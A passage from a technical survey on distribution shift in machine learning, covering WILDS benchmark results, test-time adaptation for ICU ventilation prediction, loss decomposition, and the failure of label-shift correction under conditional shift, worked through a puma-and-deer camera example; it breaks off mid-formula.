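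A more recent result supports them. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP, before any training on iWildCam, scored 8.7 at the known cameras and 11.0 at the unseen ones. Both scores are very low, but they don't suggest that the unseen cameras are harder. Ordinary fine-tuning raised them to 47.2 and 35.6. The paper's own method, which penalises the network for using internal features that the original CLIP did not use for the same picture, reached 49.6 and 38.1. A competing method scored 37.1 at the unseen cameras, a difference within the variation between runs. These scores are for a medium-sized version of CLIP. Fine-tuning a larger version had already reached 59.9 and 46.0 in 2023. Larger pretrained models have therefore improved both scores considerably, but after fine-tuning the difference between known and unseen cameras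 is still 11 to 14 points.

Regional models can do well on new images, as Fergus found in Africa. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a version of the DeepFaune classifier fine-tuned for British wildlife. On 20,212 out-of-distribution images, it identified the right species, or correctly reported no animal, 88.8% of the time, compared with 59.0% for SpeciesNet and 56.5% for the original DeepFaune. However, when labels were compared like for like, the original and British versions had almost the same macro F1 (0.855 and 0.850), so much of the gain probably came from naming species more precisely. Macro F1 was also very uncertain, because the test contained only three images each of muntjac and red squirrel. Any comparison between small groups of cameras has the same problem. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports only a weak correlation between validation and test performance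 on iWildCam.

### Estimating wealth in new countries

In PovertyMap, another WILDS dataset, models predict a number instead of a class. The input is a satellite image of one of 19,669 places in 23 African countries, with seven channels for different wavelengths and one for light at night. The target is an index of asset wealth, calculated from survey answers about household possessions. Such surveys are expensive, and in most African countries at least four years pass between them, so a model that works in countries without recent surveys would be useful.

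Koh and colleagues split the data by country in five ways and averaged the results. Each split used 13 or 14 countries for training, 4 or 5 for validation and 4 or 5 for testing.

The average wealth index varies by country from −0.4 to +0.8, so the distribution of the target changes, as in label shift. The images that go with a given level of wealth can change too. In Kenya and Uganda, thatched roofs indicate poorer households and metal roofs wealthier ones, but Koh and colleagues point out that metal roofs may indicate poorer households elsewhere. Crop health is also a clue to wealth, but what it indicates depends on the climate and on what farmers grow.

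The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual wealth, which is 1 when they lie exactly on a rising straight line. A model can get a high correlation just by telling towns from countryside, so Koh and colleagues also calculated it within each. They then trained a second model on the same amount of data sampled from all the countries, including the test countries. On the test countries, the results were:

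| Training data | All places | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries only | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| All countries | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The test countries are therefore not inherently harder, and most of the loss comes from moving to countries absent from the model's training data. This is stronger evidence than the iWildCam comparison, which lacks such a control. But the correlation would not change if a model underestimated every place by the same amount, even though an aid agency comparing those estimates with a fixed poverty line would misclassify some places.

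### Adding unlabelled data

Unlabelled inputs are much easier to collect than labels. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested whether large quantities of them help. They used the unlabelled data during training, not for online adaptation. For iWildCam, they added 819,120 pictures from 3,215 more cameras, none of which was a test camera. For PovertyMap, they added images from the test countries.

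They tested three approaches. CORAL and DANN train the network to produce internal features with similar distributions for labelled and unlabelled inputs. Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student train the network on its own predictions for the unlabelled inputs. SwAV trains the network on unlabelled images before it is trained on labelled ones. The table gives scores at unseen locations, including those for Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images from different hospitals. The PovertyMap score is the lower of the rural and urban correlations.

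| Method | iWildCam (macro F1) | PovertyMap (correlation) | Camelyon17 (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 32.2 | 0.49 | 82.0 |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 0.36 | 77.9 |
| DANN | 31.9 | 0.33 | 68.4 |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 | – | 67.7 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 0.30 | 71.0 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 0.42 | 86.7 |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 0.45 | 91.4 |

No method beat ordinary training on iWildCam or PovertyMap. When Sagawa and colleagues gave the network true labels for the extra camera-trap pictures, its score on pictures from unseen cameras rose from 32.2 to 44.0. The extra pictures therefore contained useful information that the methods failed to extract without labels.

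SwAV and Noisy Student may have succeeded on Camelyon17 because Koh and colleagues balanced the dataset so that half the images in every set contain tumour tissue, which removes label shift. This leaves mostly a conditional shift, caused by differences in how hospitals stain their slides. The balancing cannot be the whole explanation, because the other four methods lowered accuracy on the same data. Noisy Student also raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8% on FMoW, a dataset for classifying land use in satellite images, where label frequencies do differ between regions. The unlabelled images for both Camelyon17 and FMoW came from the test distribution, unlike those for iWildCam.

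### Predicting mechanical ventilation in other hospitals

Lu and Nemati (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, studied a model that predicts from health records whether an intensive-care patient will need a ventilator within 24 hours. They trained it on 24,943 stays at one institution, Site A, from 2016 to 2023. They tested it on stays at Site A in the first half of 2024, stays at Site B, and a sample of 2,069 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public dataset. Ventilation followed in 5.2% of the training stays, 5.7% of the new stays at Site A, 5.5% at Site B and 11.8% in the MIMIC-IV sample. The rate in the full MIMIC-IV data was 15.4%. A random sample of that size would almost never differ so much from the full data, so the exact size of the label shift between the training data and MIMIC-IV is doubtful.

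Their method, AdaTTT, extends the test-time training of Sun and colleagues with a substitute task suited to health records. The network learns to reconstruct hidden patient measurements, and those that matter most for predicting ventilation are hidden more often. In deployment, it takes five gradient steps on this task for each input, predicts, and then returns to its original parameters. Another loss term keeps the network's internal features for the patient close to four typical patterns from the training data.

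Lu and Nemati measured the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who will need ventilation than to one who will not:

| Method | Site A, 2024 (%) | Site B (%) | MIMIC-IV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 84.01 | 83.75 | 75.28 |
| Tent | 82.19 | 83.06 | 74.34 |
| Test-time training, uniform masking | 82.55 | 82.81 | 76.45 |
| AdaTTT | 85.02 | 84.10 | 77.17 |

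The AUC compares pairs of patients, one from each class, so it does not depend on how common the classes are and would stay the same under pure label shift, apart from sampling noise. The unadapted model's drop of almost nine points between Site A and MIMIC-IV therefore indicates that the patients' records changed within the classes too. Re-weighting could not recover any of this drop, because with two classes it raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk without changing their order, and the AUC depends only on the order.

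AdaTTT had the highest AUC everywhere, but its gains were small, at 0.4 to 1.9 points. Lu and Nemati report standard errors of at most 0.12 points, which measure variation across repeated runs on the same patients. Site A had only 104 ventilated patients, and a standard approximation gives an error of about 2.5 points from the choice of patients. The error is smaller when two methods are compared on the same patients.

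Lu and Nemati also measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. AdaTTT reduced it from 0.089 to 0.086 at Site A and from 0.111 to 0.106 on MIMIC-IV. Giving every patient at Site A a risk of 5.7% would produce a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. If they counted each stay once, the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated even at its own institution, and re-weighting them would give unreliable results.

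When the team kept the updated parameters from one patient to the next instead of resetting them, the AUC at Site B and on MIMIC-IV rose at first, then gradually declined. They attribute the decline to accumulated noise from the updates. They also warn that the method may fail under extreme "conditional shifts" (changes in p(y|x)), for example when clinical practice differs. Doctors decide whether to ventilate a patient, so two hospitals may treat identical patients differently, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the difference.

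### Attributing a drop in performance

A fall in accuracy does not show which change caused it. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed DISDE, a method that attributes part of the fall to changed inputs and part to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

Let R_old(x) be the model's expected loss on input x when the outcome follows the old relation p_old(y|x), and R_new(x) the loss under the new one. The two can be compared only on inputs that occur at both locations. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution of inputs,

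s(x) ∝ p_old(x) p_new(x) / [p_old(x) + p_new(x)]

which is large only where both densities are large. Writing E_old, E_s and E_new for averages over the old, shared and new inputs, the increase in loss is the sum of three terms:

- **Change from old to shared inputs:** E_s[R_old] − E_old[R_old]
- **Change in the relation:** E_s[R_new − R_old]
- **Change from shared to new inputs:** E_new[R_new] − E_s[R_new]

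Suppose that 80% of the old photographs were taken by day and 20% at night, and that the model's error rate is 10% on day photographs and 30% on night ones. At a new camera, 40% are from the day and 60% from the night, and the error rates are 15% and 40%. The average error rises from 14% to 30%. The shared distribution gives day a weight of 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267 and night 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15, or 64% and 36% after normalising. On this mixture, the error is 17.2% at the old rates and 24% at the new ones. The error therefore rises by 3.2 percentage points between the old mixture and the shared one, 6.8 points when the rates change, and 6 points between the shared mixture and the new one. In total, 9.2 points come from the larger share of night photographs and 6.8 from the changed relation between input and label.

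For real images, p_old(x) and p_new(x) are unknown, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which location an input came from. If it sees equal numbers from both, they weight each old example by its predicted probability of being new, and each new example by its predicted probability of being old. This step needs only inputs, but computing R_new, the model's loss at the new location, also requires labels. In the example, developers could find the 60% share of night photographs and the 3.2-point term from unlabelled pictures, but they would need labels to find the error rates of 15% and 40% and the other two terms. The method is meant for developers who have enough new labels to evaluate a model but too few to train one.

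Cai and colleagues tested it on predicting employment from census data and on classifying land use in FMoW. For the satellite images, they applied the decomposition to the network's internal features instead of the raw pixels. The values are losses of accuracy in percentage points:

| Case | Old to shared inputs | Relation | Shared to new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
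| Employment, ages up to 25 to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Land use, standard training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Land use, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

In the Maryland case, the researchers deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland are more educated on average, so people with the same inputs have different chances of employment in the two states. The decomposition correctly assigned most of the loss to the change in the input-label relation, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In the age case, the decomposition correctly assigned the loss to people unlike those in the training data.

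The results for DANN suggest why it didn't help in the tests by Sagawa and colleagues. DANN made the features of old and new images more alike, which reduced the losses from changed inputs, but the same features then corresponded to different kinds of land use. Label shift can cause this. If a class makes up 80% of the old images and 20% of the new ones, a classifier whose features have the same distribution in both sets will predict that class equally often in both, so it must misclassify many images in at least one.

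The "relation" term can include label shift as well as conditional shift, because both change p(y|x). To separate the two, developers can replace x with the label y in the decomposition, an option that Cai and colleagues mention. If day and night in the example were two species, 9.2 points would come from changed species frequencies and 6.8 from changed error rates within each species. This version still requires labels from the new location.

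DISDE requires some overlap between the old and new inputs. It applies only to losses that are averages over individual examples, so it can decompose the fall in accuracy on iWildCam but not the fall in macro F1.

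## How the label-shift correction goes wrong, worked in numbers

The confusion-matrix estimator assumes that the classifier's error rates at the old locations still hold at the new one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this "the strongest assumption here". A two-class example shows what happens when the error rates change.

### Pumas and deer at a new camera

Suppose that developers train a camera classifier on equal numbers of pumas and deer. On held-out photographs from the same cameras, it labels 90% of pumas and 10% of deer as pumas, or "flags" them for short. At a new camera, 10% of the animals are pumas. With two classes, the estimator reduces to

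estimated share of pumas = (share flagged − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1)

The numerator subtracts the flags that would occur if every animal were a deer. The denominator is the increase in the flagged share between a site with only deer and a site with only pumas. The table gives the result for three possible pairs of flag rates at the new camera:

| Pumas flagged | Deer flagged | Share of all animals flagged | Estimated share of pumas |
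|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% | 10% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34% | 30% |
| 70% | 60% | 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 61% | 64% |

If only the label frequencies have changed, the estimate is exact. If the model now flags 70% of pumas and 30% of deer, perhaps because deer in dry grass look more like pumas, the estimate is 30% when the true share is 10%. That is still closer than the training share of 50%.

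At rates of 70% and 60%, the correction shifts predictions in the wrong direction. Pumas are rarer than in training, but the method estimates that they are more common, so re-weighting multiplies the odds of puma by 1.76 when it should divide them by 9. A photograph to which the classifier gives a 0.4 probability of puma ends up at 0.54 and is classified as a puma. With the true frequencies, it would have ended up at 0.07.

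Error rates change between real cameras. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) reports that accuracy fell by roughly 30% at unseen locations and the error almost doubled. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the drop to about 15%. Cropping doesn't change how common each species is, so the part of the drop it removed probably came from backgrounds.

### Different sites with the same share of flags

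A camera where 30% of the animals are pumas and the flag rates have not changed would also produce the 34% in the second row, since 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. So would a camera with 50% pumas and flag rates of 60% and 8%. The flagged share gives one equation in three unknowns: the share of pumas and the two flag rates.

A flagged photograph shows a puma 79% of the time at the site with 30% pumas and unchanged rates (0.27/0.34), but only 21% of the time at the site with 10% pumas (0.07/0.34). A method that uses only the flags must assign a flagged photograph the same probability of showing a puma at both sites, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

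If the old flag rates still hold, the flagged share must lie between 10% and 90%. Only a share outside that range would rule out pure label shift, and all three rows of the table lie well inside it.

Looking at the whole photograph instead of the flag can reveal more changes, such as snow that no training picture contained, but it does not determine how many pumas there are. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, consider a new location where the inputs have exactly the same distribution as before. A method that uses only inputs would detect no change, even though their labels could be anything. Identifying a joint shift therefore requires either labels from the new location or assumptions about which changes are possible.

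### The size of the bias

Let C0 be the confusion matrix at the old locations and Ct the one at the new location, with a row for each true class, and let q be the true label frequencies. The average prediction is Ctᵀ q, so the average estimate is (C0ᵀ)⁻¹ Ctᵀ q. Subtracting q, which equals (C0ᵀ)⁻¹ C0ᵀ q, gives

bias = (C0ᵀ)⁻¹ (Ct − C0)ᵀ q

For flag rates of 70% and 30%, the two parts are

(Ct − C0)ᵀ q = [−0.2, 0.2; 0.2, −0.2] (0.1, 0.9) = (0.16, −0.16)

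(C0ᵀ)⁻¹ (0.16, −0.16) = [1.125, −0.125; −0.125, 1.125] (0.16, −0.16) = (0.20, −0.20)

The first line is the surplus of flags, which is 16 percentage points (34% instead of the expected 18%). Multiplying by the inverse matrix enlarges it by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, to 20 points. The two entries of the bias sum to zero, so the estimated frequencies still add up to 100% and look plausible.

A change in a class's flag rate affects the estimate in proportion to how common the class is. With 10% pumas, a one-point change in the flag rate for deer shifts the estimate nine times as much as a one-point change for pumas. Changes can also offset each other. If the flag rates are 54% for pumas and 14% for deer, the classifier again flags 18% of animals and the estimate is exactly 10%, although it now misses almost half of the pumas.

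**More data does not help**, because the number of photographs does not appear in the formula. With 34% of animals flagged, an estimate from one photograph has a standard deviation of 0.59, and averaging 10,000 of them reduces this to 0.006. The 95% interval then runs from 28.8% to 31.2% and excludes the true value of 10%. Lipton and colleagues proved that under pure label shift the estimate converges to the true frequencies as the samples grow, but here it converges to 30%.

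**A nearly singular C0 magnifies the bias.** A weaker classifier might flag 60% of pumas and 40% of deer at the old cameras, which would reduce the denominator from 0.8 to 0.2. If the flag rate for deer then rises by five points at the new camera, the estimate is 22.5 points too high, compared with 5.6 points for the better classifier. With more than two classes, the smallest singular value of C0, σ, takes the place of the denominator, and the inverse can lengthen an error by a factor of up to 1/σ. The same factor enlarges random noise, so it appears in several of the regret bounds in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, which assume pure label shift.

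Small denominators make the estimates unstable in practice. In its tests of pure label shift, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* found a denominator below 0.05 in 46 of the 100 worst estimates from the two-class formula. The worst errors came from very unbalanced training sets. The formula dates from 1978, and researchers also use it to correct the verdicts of a language model that grades other models' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability there. Measuring the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another also assumes that the rates stay the same, much like moving a confusion matrix from one camera to another.

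The EM method, the main alternative to the confusion matrix, has a similar weakness. It computes a maximum-likelihood estimate, and Lecestre (2025) proved in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* that such estimates are robust to small violations of the label shift assumption. Apart from sampling noise, the error is at most proportional to the change in p(x|y) divided by a measure of how well separated the classes are. For the flags in the puma example, this measure is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same denominator as before. Small conditional shifts therefore cause limited error when the classes are easy to tell apart, but the guarantee is weak for large shifts.

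### What happens to the regret bounds

The online methods also use the old confusion matrix to estimate the loss. The original puma classifier misclassifies 10% of each species at the old cameras, so its estimated error rate is 10% whatever the estimated frequencies are. Its actual error rate at the new camera is 30% in the second row of the table and 57% in the third, so the problem can't be detected from the estimated loss.

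In the second row, Wu and colleagues' gradient descent therefore optimises for a hypothetical camera where 30% of the animals are pumas and both species look as they did in training. The regret bound holds for that camera but gives no guarantee for the real one.

The later bound on dynamic regret, which depends on the summed distance between the estimated and true frequencies, fails more visibly. A constant bias adds the same amount at every step, so the sum grows in proportion to the length of the stream. *Online Feature Updates* gives this kind of guarantee, bounding the average loss by the loss from re-weighting with the true frequencies plus an estimation term that shrinks over time. Under conditional shift, the estimation term stops shrinking, and the loss from re-weighting with the true frequencies may already be large.

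### Three errors, and why the true frequencies cure only one

To see how large the first part can be, suppose the puma classifier gives flagged photographs a 0.9 probability of puma and all others 0.1. These values are calibrated at the old cameras, where pumas make up half of all animals and 90% of the flagged ones.

The table compares the Brier scores (lower is better) of different ways of using these outputs at the new camera, where 10% of the animals are pumas. The last column shows the score from replacing each output with the actual share of pumas among the photographs that receive it, which is the best score possible with these flags.

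| Flag rates (pumas, deer) | No correction | Estimated frequencies | True frequencies | Best use of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 0.090 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 70%, 30% | 0.250 | 0.202 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| 70%, 60% | 0.466 | 0.509 | 0.182 | 0.090 |

Under pure label shift, re-weighting achieves the best possible score. In the second row, it leaves a score of 0.202, which is 0.147 above that. This excess has three sources:

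- **A wrong frequency estimate** accounts for 0.088. Replacing the estimate of 30% with the true 10% lowers the score from 0.202 to 0.114.
- **Lost calibration** accounts for 0.030. After re-weighting with the true frequencies, flagged photographs have a 0.5 probability of puma, but only 21% of them show pumas. The re-weighting formula still treats a flag as nine times as likely for a puma as for a deer, and the ratio is now 0.7/0.3, or 2.3.
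- **Wrong class probabilities before re-weighting** account for the remaining 0.029. More deer now receive 0.9 and more pumas receive 0.1. Even someone who knew exactly what each output meant at this camera could not tell which of the flagged animals were deer.

Even a perfect frequency estimate therefore removes only the first error. Ignoring the photographs and giving every animal a 10% probability of being a puma would score 0.090, which is better than re-weighting with the true frequencies in both rows with conditional shift.

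New labels could repair the calibration by showing how many flagged animals are pumas. Reducing the third error requires a classifier that better separates the two species at this camera. Temperature scaling on data from the old cameras does neither, because calibration holds only for the distribution it was measured on.

Re-weighting can score better with a wrong frequency than with the true one. For flag rates of 70% and 30%, the lowest Brier score it can reach is about 0.085, which requires assuming that only about 3% of the animals are pumas. This understated frequency compensates for the overstated evidence in each flag. Even if the estimates were perfect, the gap between the true frequencies and the best weights would add the non-shrinking term to the regret bound for Follow The History.

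### When the correction still helps

Write q for the true share of pumas, q0 for the training share, t0 and f0 for the old flag rates for pumas and deer, and t and f for the new ones. The estimate is closer to the truth than the training share is when

|q (t − t0) + (1 − q)(f − f0)| < (t0 − f0) |q − q0|

The left side is the unexpected change in the flagged share. The right side is the change that the label shift alone would cause. The correction can therefore withstand more conditional shift when the label frequencies have moved further and when the classifier separates the classes well. In the example, the right side is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the classifier flags 70% of pumas, the estimate is more accurate than the training share as long as the classifier flags fewer than about 48% of deer. If the label frequencies have not changed, the right side is zero, and any bias makes the estimate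 worse than the training share.

But a better frequency estimate can still lead to worse predictions. Suppose that 40% of the animals at another camera are pumas and the classifier has become more cautious, flagging 85% of pumas and 5% of deer. The estimate is 34%, which is closer to the true 40% than 50% is. Yet the correction raises the Brier score from 0.082 to 0.086, and re-weighting with the true frequencies gives 0.084, still worse than no correction. This happens because the classifier already misses more pumas than before, and re-weighting lowers its probabilities for pumas further.

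*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* reports the most direct published test of frequency estimates under conditional shift. The team trained classifiers to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews, using 5,000 reviews of books, electronics or a mixture of both, then estimated the share of positive reviews in sets of 500. The team classed a change of product type as covariate shift, but it is also a conditional shift because it changes the words used in both positive and negative reviews.

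Half of the training reviews were positive. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points. The last column, which follows from the design of the test, gives the error of assuming that half of the reviews are still positive.

| Training and test reviews | True positive share | Raw count of predictions | Confusion matrix | EM | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture | 25% | 7.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 25 |
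| Electronics to books | 25% | 2.9 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 25 |
| Books to electronics | 25% | 19.4 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 25 |
| Same mixture | 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Electronics to books | 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Books to electronics | 50% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 0 |

Both corrections were more accurate than the training share when the share of positive reviews had changed, even after a complete change of product, but they did harm when that share had stayed the same, as the inequality predicts. Smaller conditional shifts did much less damage. When the proportion of book reviews differed by half between training and test, and the true positive share was 25%, the confusion-matrix estimate was off by 2.2 or 3.5 points, depending on the direction, and the raw count by 7.0 or 9.7. These tests measured only the frequency estimates, not whether re-weighting improved predictions for individual reviews.

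The same team tested a change within one class by adding or removing only positive book reviews. The corrections became less accurate than under pure label shift, and the raw count became more accurate. The raw count would normally have been too high when positive reviews were rare. But most of the remaining positive reviews were about electronics, which the classifier recognised less well, so it missed more of them and the count fell towards the true value. The team concluded that the adjustments "can become detrimental" when p(x|y) changes and that there is no general way to tell reliably which kind of shift has occurred.

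### Error rates that differ between countries

Cause-of-death estimation is a real case in which the confusion matrix changes between locations. In many poorer countries, an algorithm assigns a cause from an interview with the family, and statisticians then correct the totals using its known error rates. Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices*, compared the output of one such algorithm with diagnoses from tissue samples for 570 newborns who died in hospitals in six countries. An earlier correction for Mozambique had pooled data from all the countries, but the error rates differed substantially between them, especially for infections and complications during birth.

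Measuring a separate matrix in each country would avoid this bias, but the estimates would be very noisy. With five causes and six countries, there were fewer than four deaths per matrix entry on average. The algorithm also never predicted congenital malformation, which leaves a column of zeros in the matrix. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the plain estimator could not separate all five causes.

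Pramanik and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that pulls each country's error rates towards the pooled ones when local data are scarce. Compared with pooling, the model reduced bias in the estimated error rates for 73% of the combinations of true and predicted cause, and by at least 44% for half of all combinations. These figures don't measure bias in the corrected shares of deaths.

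The team then left out one country at a time and predicted its error rates from the others. When the model had no local diagnoses, its best estimates were about the same as the pooled rates. Its uncertainty intervals were wider and generally more accurate, because they allowed for differences between countries.

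## Assumptions that make both shifts recoverable without labels

Unlabelled inputs alone cannot identify an arbitrary joint shift, as the previous section's example of cameras with equal flag rates showed. Researchers have therefore proposed assumptions that are weaker than pure label shift or pure covariate shift but still limit which joint shifts are possible.

### A representation that keeps each class stable

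Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, assume that some function h(x) of the input, called a representation, satisfies

p_new(h(x)|y) = p_old(h(x)|y) for every class y

Label shift is the special case h(x) = x. Their example is handwritten digits from two collections. The pixels differ, but a 7 may have roughly the same contour in both, so h could extract contours. For camera traps, h might keep the animal's shape and discard the vegetation.

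Given such an h, the methods for pure label shift work again with h(x) in place of x. A classifier that uses only h(x) has the same confusion matrix at both locations, so the estimator finds the right label frequencies. Each class also keeps its old error rate, which gives the paper's guarantee:

old error + new error ≤ 2 × (highest error rate of any class at the old location)

If the classifier mislabels at most 10% of the images of each species at the old cameras, a change in the mix of species alone cannot raise its error above 10% at the new camera.

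A second bound covers representations that are only roughly stable. With k classes, the old and new error rates differ by at most

Σ |p_new(y) − p_old(y)| × (highest old class error) + 2(k − 1) × (largest change in any rate of confusing one class with another)

In the puma example, the share of pumas fell from 50% to 10%. The flag rate fell from 90% to 70% for pumas and rose from 10% to 30% for non-pumas. The bound on the increase in error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the actual increase was 0.20. Calculating the second term requires labels from the new location.

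A function that gives every input the same value satisfies the definition but is useless. If every photograph has one correct answer, a function that always names the right species also satisfies it. Finding a useful h without knowing the new labels is hard.

One testable requirement is that the new distribution of h(x) must be a re-weighted mixture of the old class distributions. Passing this test proves little, because the flags in the puma example pass it even though both flag rates have changed. The test is conclusive if each class stays within its own separate region of h(x) at both locations, but checking that at the new location requires labels.

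The paper also bounds the change in p(h(x)|y) by a sum that includes the new error rate divided by the frequency of the rarest class. If the error rate is 5% and the rarest species appears in 1% of photographs, this term alone is 5. The change cannot exceed 1 on the scale used, so the bound does not limit it at such a site.

To look for h in practice, Tachet des Combes and colleagues modified DANN and two similar methods. Before matching the features of new and old images, the weighted version of DANN re-weights the old ones by the estimated class ratios, which it updates after each pass through the data. The team tested it on digits and on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in different styles. They also created larger label shifts by keeping only 30% of the training examples for half of the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent:

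| Method | Digits | Digits, larger label shift | Office-Home | Office-Home, larger label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2 | 75.7 | 56.4 | 51.3 |
| DANN | 93.2 | 83.2 | 59.6 | 51.8 |
| Weighted DANN | 94.9 | 92.5 | 62.3 | 57.6 |
| Weighted DANN, true class ratios | 95.3 | 94.5 | 64.7 | 60.9 |

Weighting helped most when the label shift was large, as the theory predicts. But each score is the best test accuracy at any point in training, and nobody can find that point without test labels. The team chose this measure to make the comparison fair to DANN, whose accuracy declined as training went on.

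An error in the estimated ratios can also persist from one estimate to the next. If the network makes no mistakes on old images and has learned features that place 30% of the new photographs among the pumas, the next estimate will be 30% pumas, whatever the true share is. In the digits experiment, the estimates moved towards the true ratios but did not reach them. *Online Feature Updates* applies the same assumption to streams.

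### Shifts in only a few features

Chen and colleagues limit the number of features that can change. Under **sparse joint shift**, the labels and at most m of the d input features shift together. The other features keep their old distribution once the label and the shifted features are fixed:

p_new(x_other | x_shifted, y) = p_old(x_other | x_shifted, y)

They simulated such a shift with COVID-19 test records. In the old data, 40% of both young and elderly people tested positive. In the new data, 50% of the young and 80% of the elderly did. Half the people in each dataset were elderly, so the elderly share of positive cases rose from 50% to 62%, which is a conditional shift.

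Within each age group, this is ordinary label shift. If we knew that age was the shifted feature, we could re-weight the predictions separately for each group. When the old model gives a person a 40% chance of being positive, the corrected figure is 80% for an older person and 50% for a young one. A single correction for the whole population would give both 65%.

Finding the feature is harder. The age distribution was the same in both datasets, while the distributions of most other features changed because there were more positive cases. Searching for the feature whose distribution changed the most would therefore have missed age.

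Chen and colleagues proved when unlabelled inputs are enough to determine the new joint distribution. With the shifted features held fixed, along with any other m features that might have shifted instead, the remaining features must have linearly independent distributions across the classes. This means that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. With two classes, the distributions only have to differ. For example, positive and negative people of the same age must still have different symptoms. If m is more than half of d, the two sets can together include every feature, leaving none to distinguish the classes.

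Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, proved an identifiability result that generalises the confusion-matrix method. He also showed that if the sparse joint shift assumption holds for one set of shifted features, it still holds when more features are added to that set. Each addition, however, leaves fewer features for identifying the shift. If the set contains every feature, any shift satisfies the assumption.

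Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SEES, estimates how much a model's accuracy has changed:

1. Choose weights w(x,y) that depend only on the label and at most m features.
2. Multiply the old examples by these weights and compare their inputs with the new inputs, ignoring labels.
3. Keep the weights that give the closest match.
4. Average the model's errors on the old examples using these weights, and subtract its ordinary old error rate.

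SEES-d, for discrete features, tries every set of m features and fits the weights by linear regression. SEES-c, for continuous features, builds the weights from user-supplied functions and penalises weights that depend on many features.

In the COVID-19 test, the true accuracy gap was 15.5 percentage points. SEES-d identified age and estimated a gap of 16.7 points. The confusion-matrix method, which assumes label shift, estimated 26.3 points, and a method that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6.

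The team also tested three prediction tasks with real shifts, between US states for employment and income and between years for insurance. These are the typical errors in the estimated accuracy gap (root mean square, in percentage points):

| Method | Employment | Income | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-c | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| SEES-d | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Label shift assumption | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
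| Covariate shift assumption | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

SEES-c was the most accurate on all three tasks, but SEES-d did slightly worse than the label-shift method on insurance. There is no reason to think that exactly one or two features shifted in these data, so SEES can be useful when its assumption is only roughly true. In simulations, its errors usually grew with the number of shifted features, and under pure label shift it did slightly worse than the confusion-matrix method. Tasche also found inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could keep them from reaching the best solution.

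The assumption suits tabular data better than photographs, because a new background changes thousands of pixels. Tasche's more general definition helps somewhat, since it lets the shifted quantity be a function of all the features, such as a picture's overall brightness. But a change in vegetation is hard to express as one or two such quantities.

### Separate factors for inputs and labels

He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, allow every part of the input to change but restrict how the change can interact with the label. Their assumption is

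p_new(x,y) / p_old(x,y) = u(x) v(y)

A constant u gives label shift and a constant v gives covariate shift. For a particular photograph, u(x) is the same for every class and disappears when the probabilities are normalised:

p_new(y|x) ∝ v(y) × p_old(y|x)

This is the re-weighting formula with v(y) in place of the ratio of class frequencies. One number per class would therefore correct every prediction, even though p(x|y) has changed.

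*Factorizable joint shift revisited* proves that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, pumas might become rarer, and then a new trigger might make the camera take more of its photographs at night. The second change is a covariate shift if each night photograph is as likely to show a puma as the same picture would have been before the new trigger.

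Unlabelled inputs do not determine v, as Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, pointed out. For any positive v, setting

u(x) = [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] / Σ v(y) p_old(y|x)

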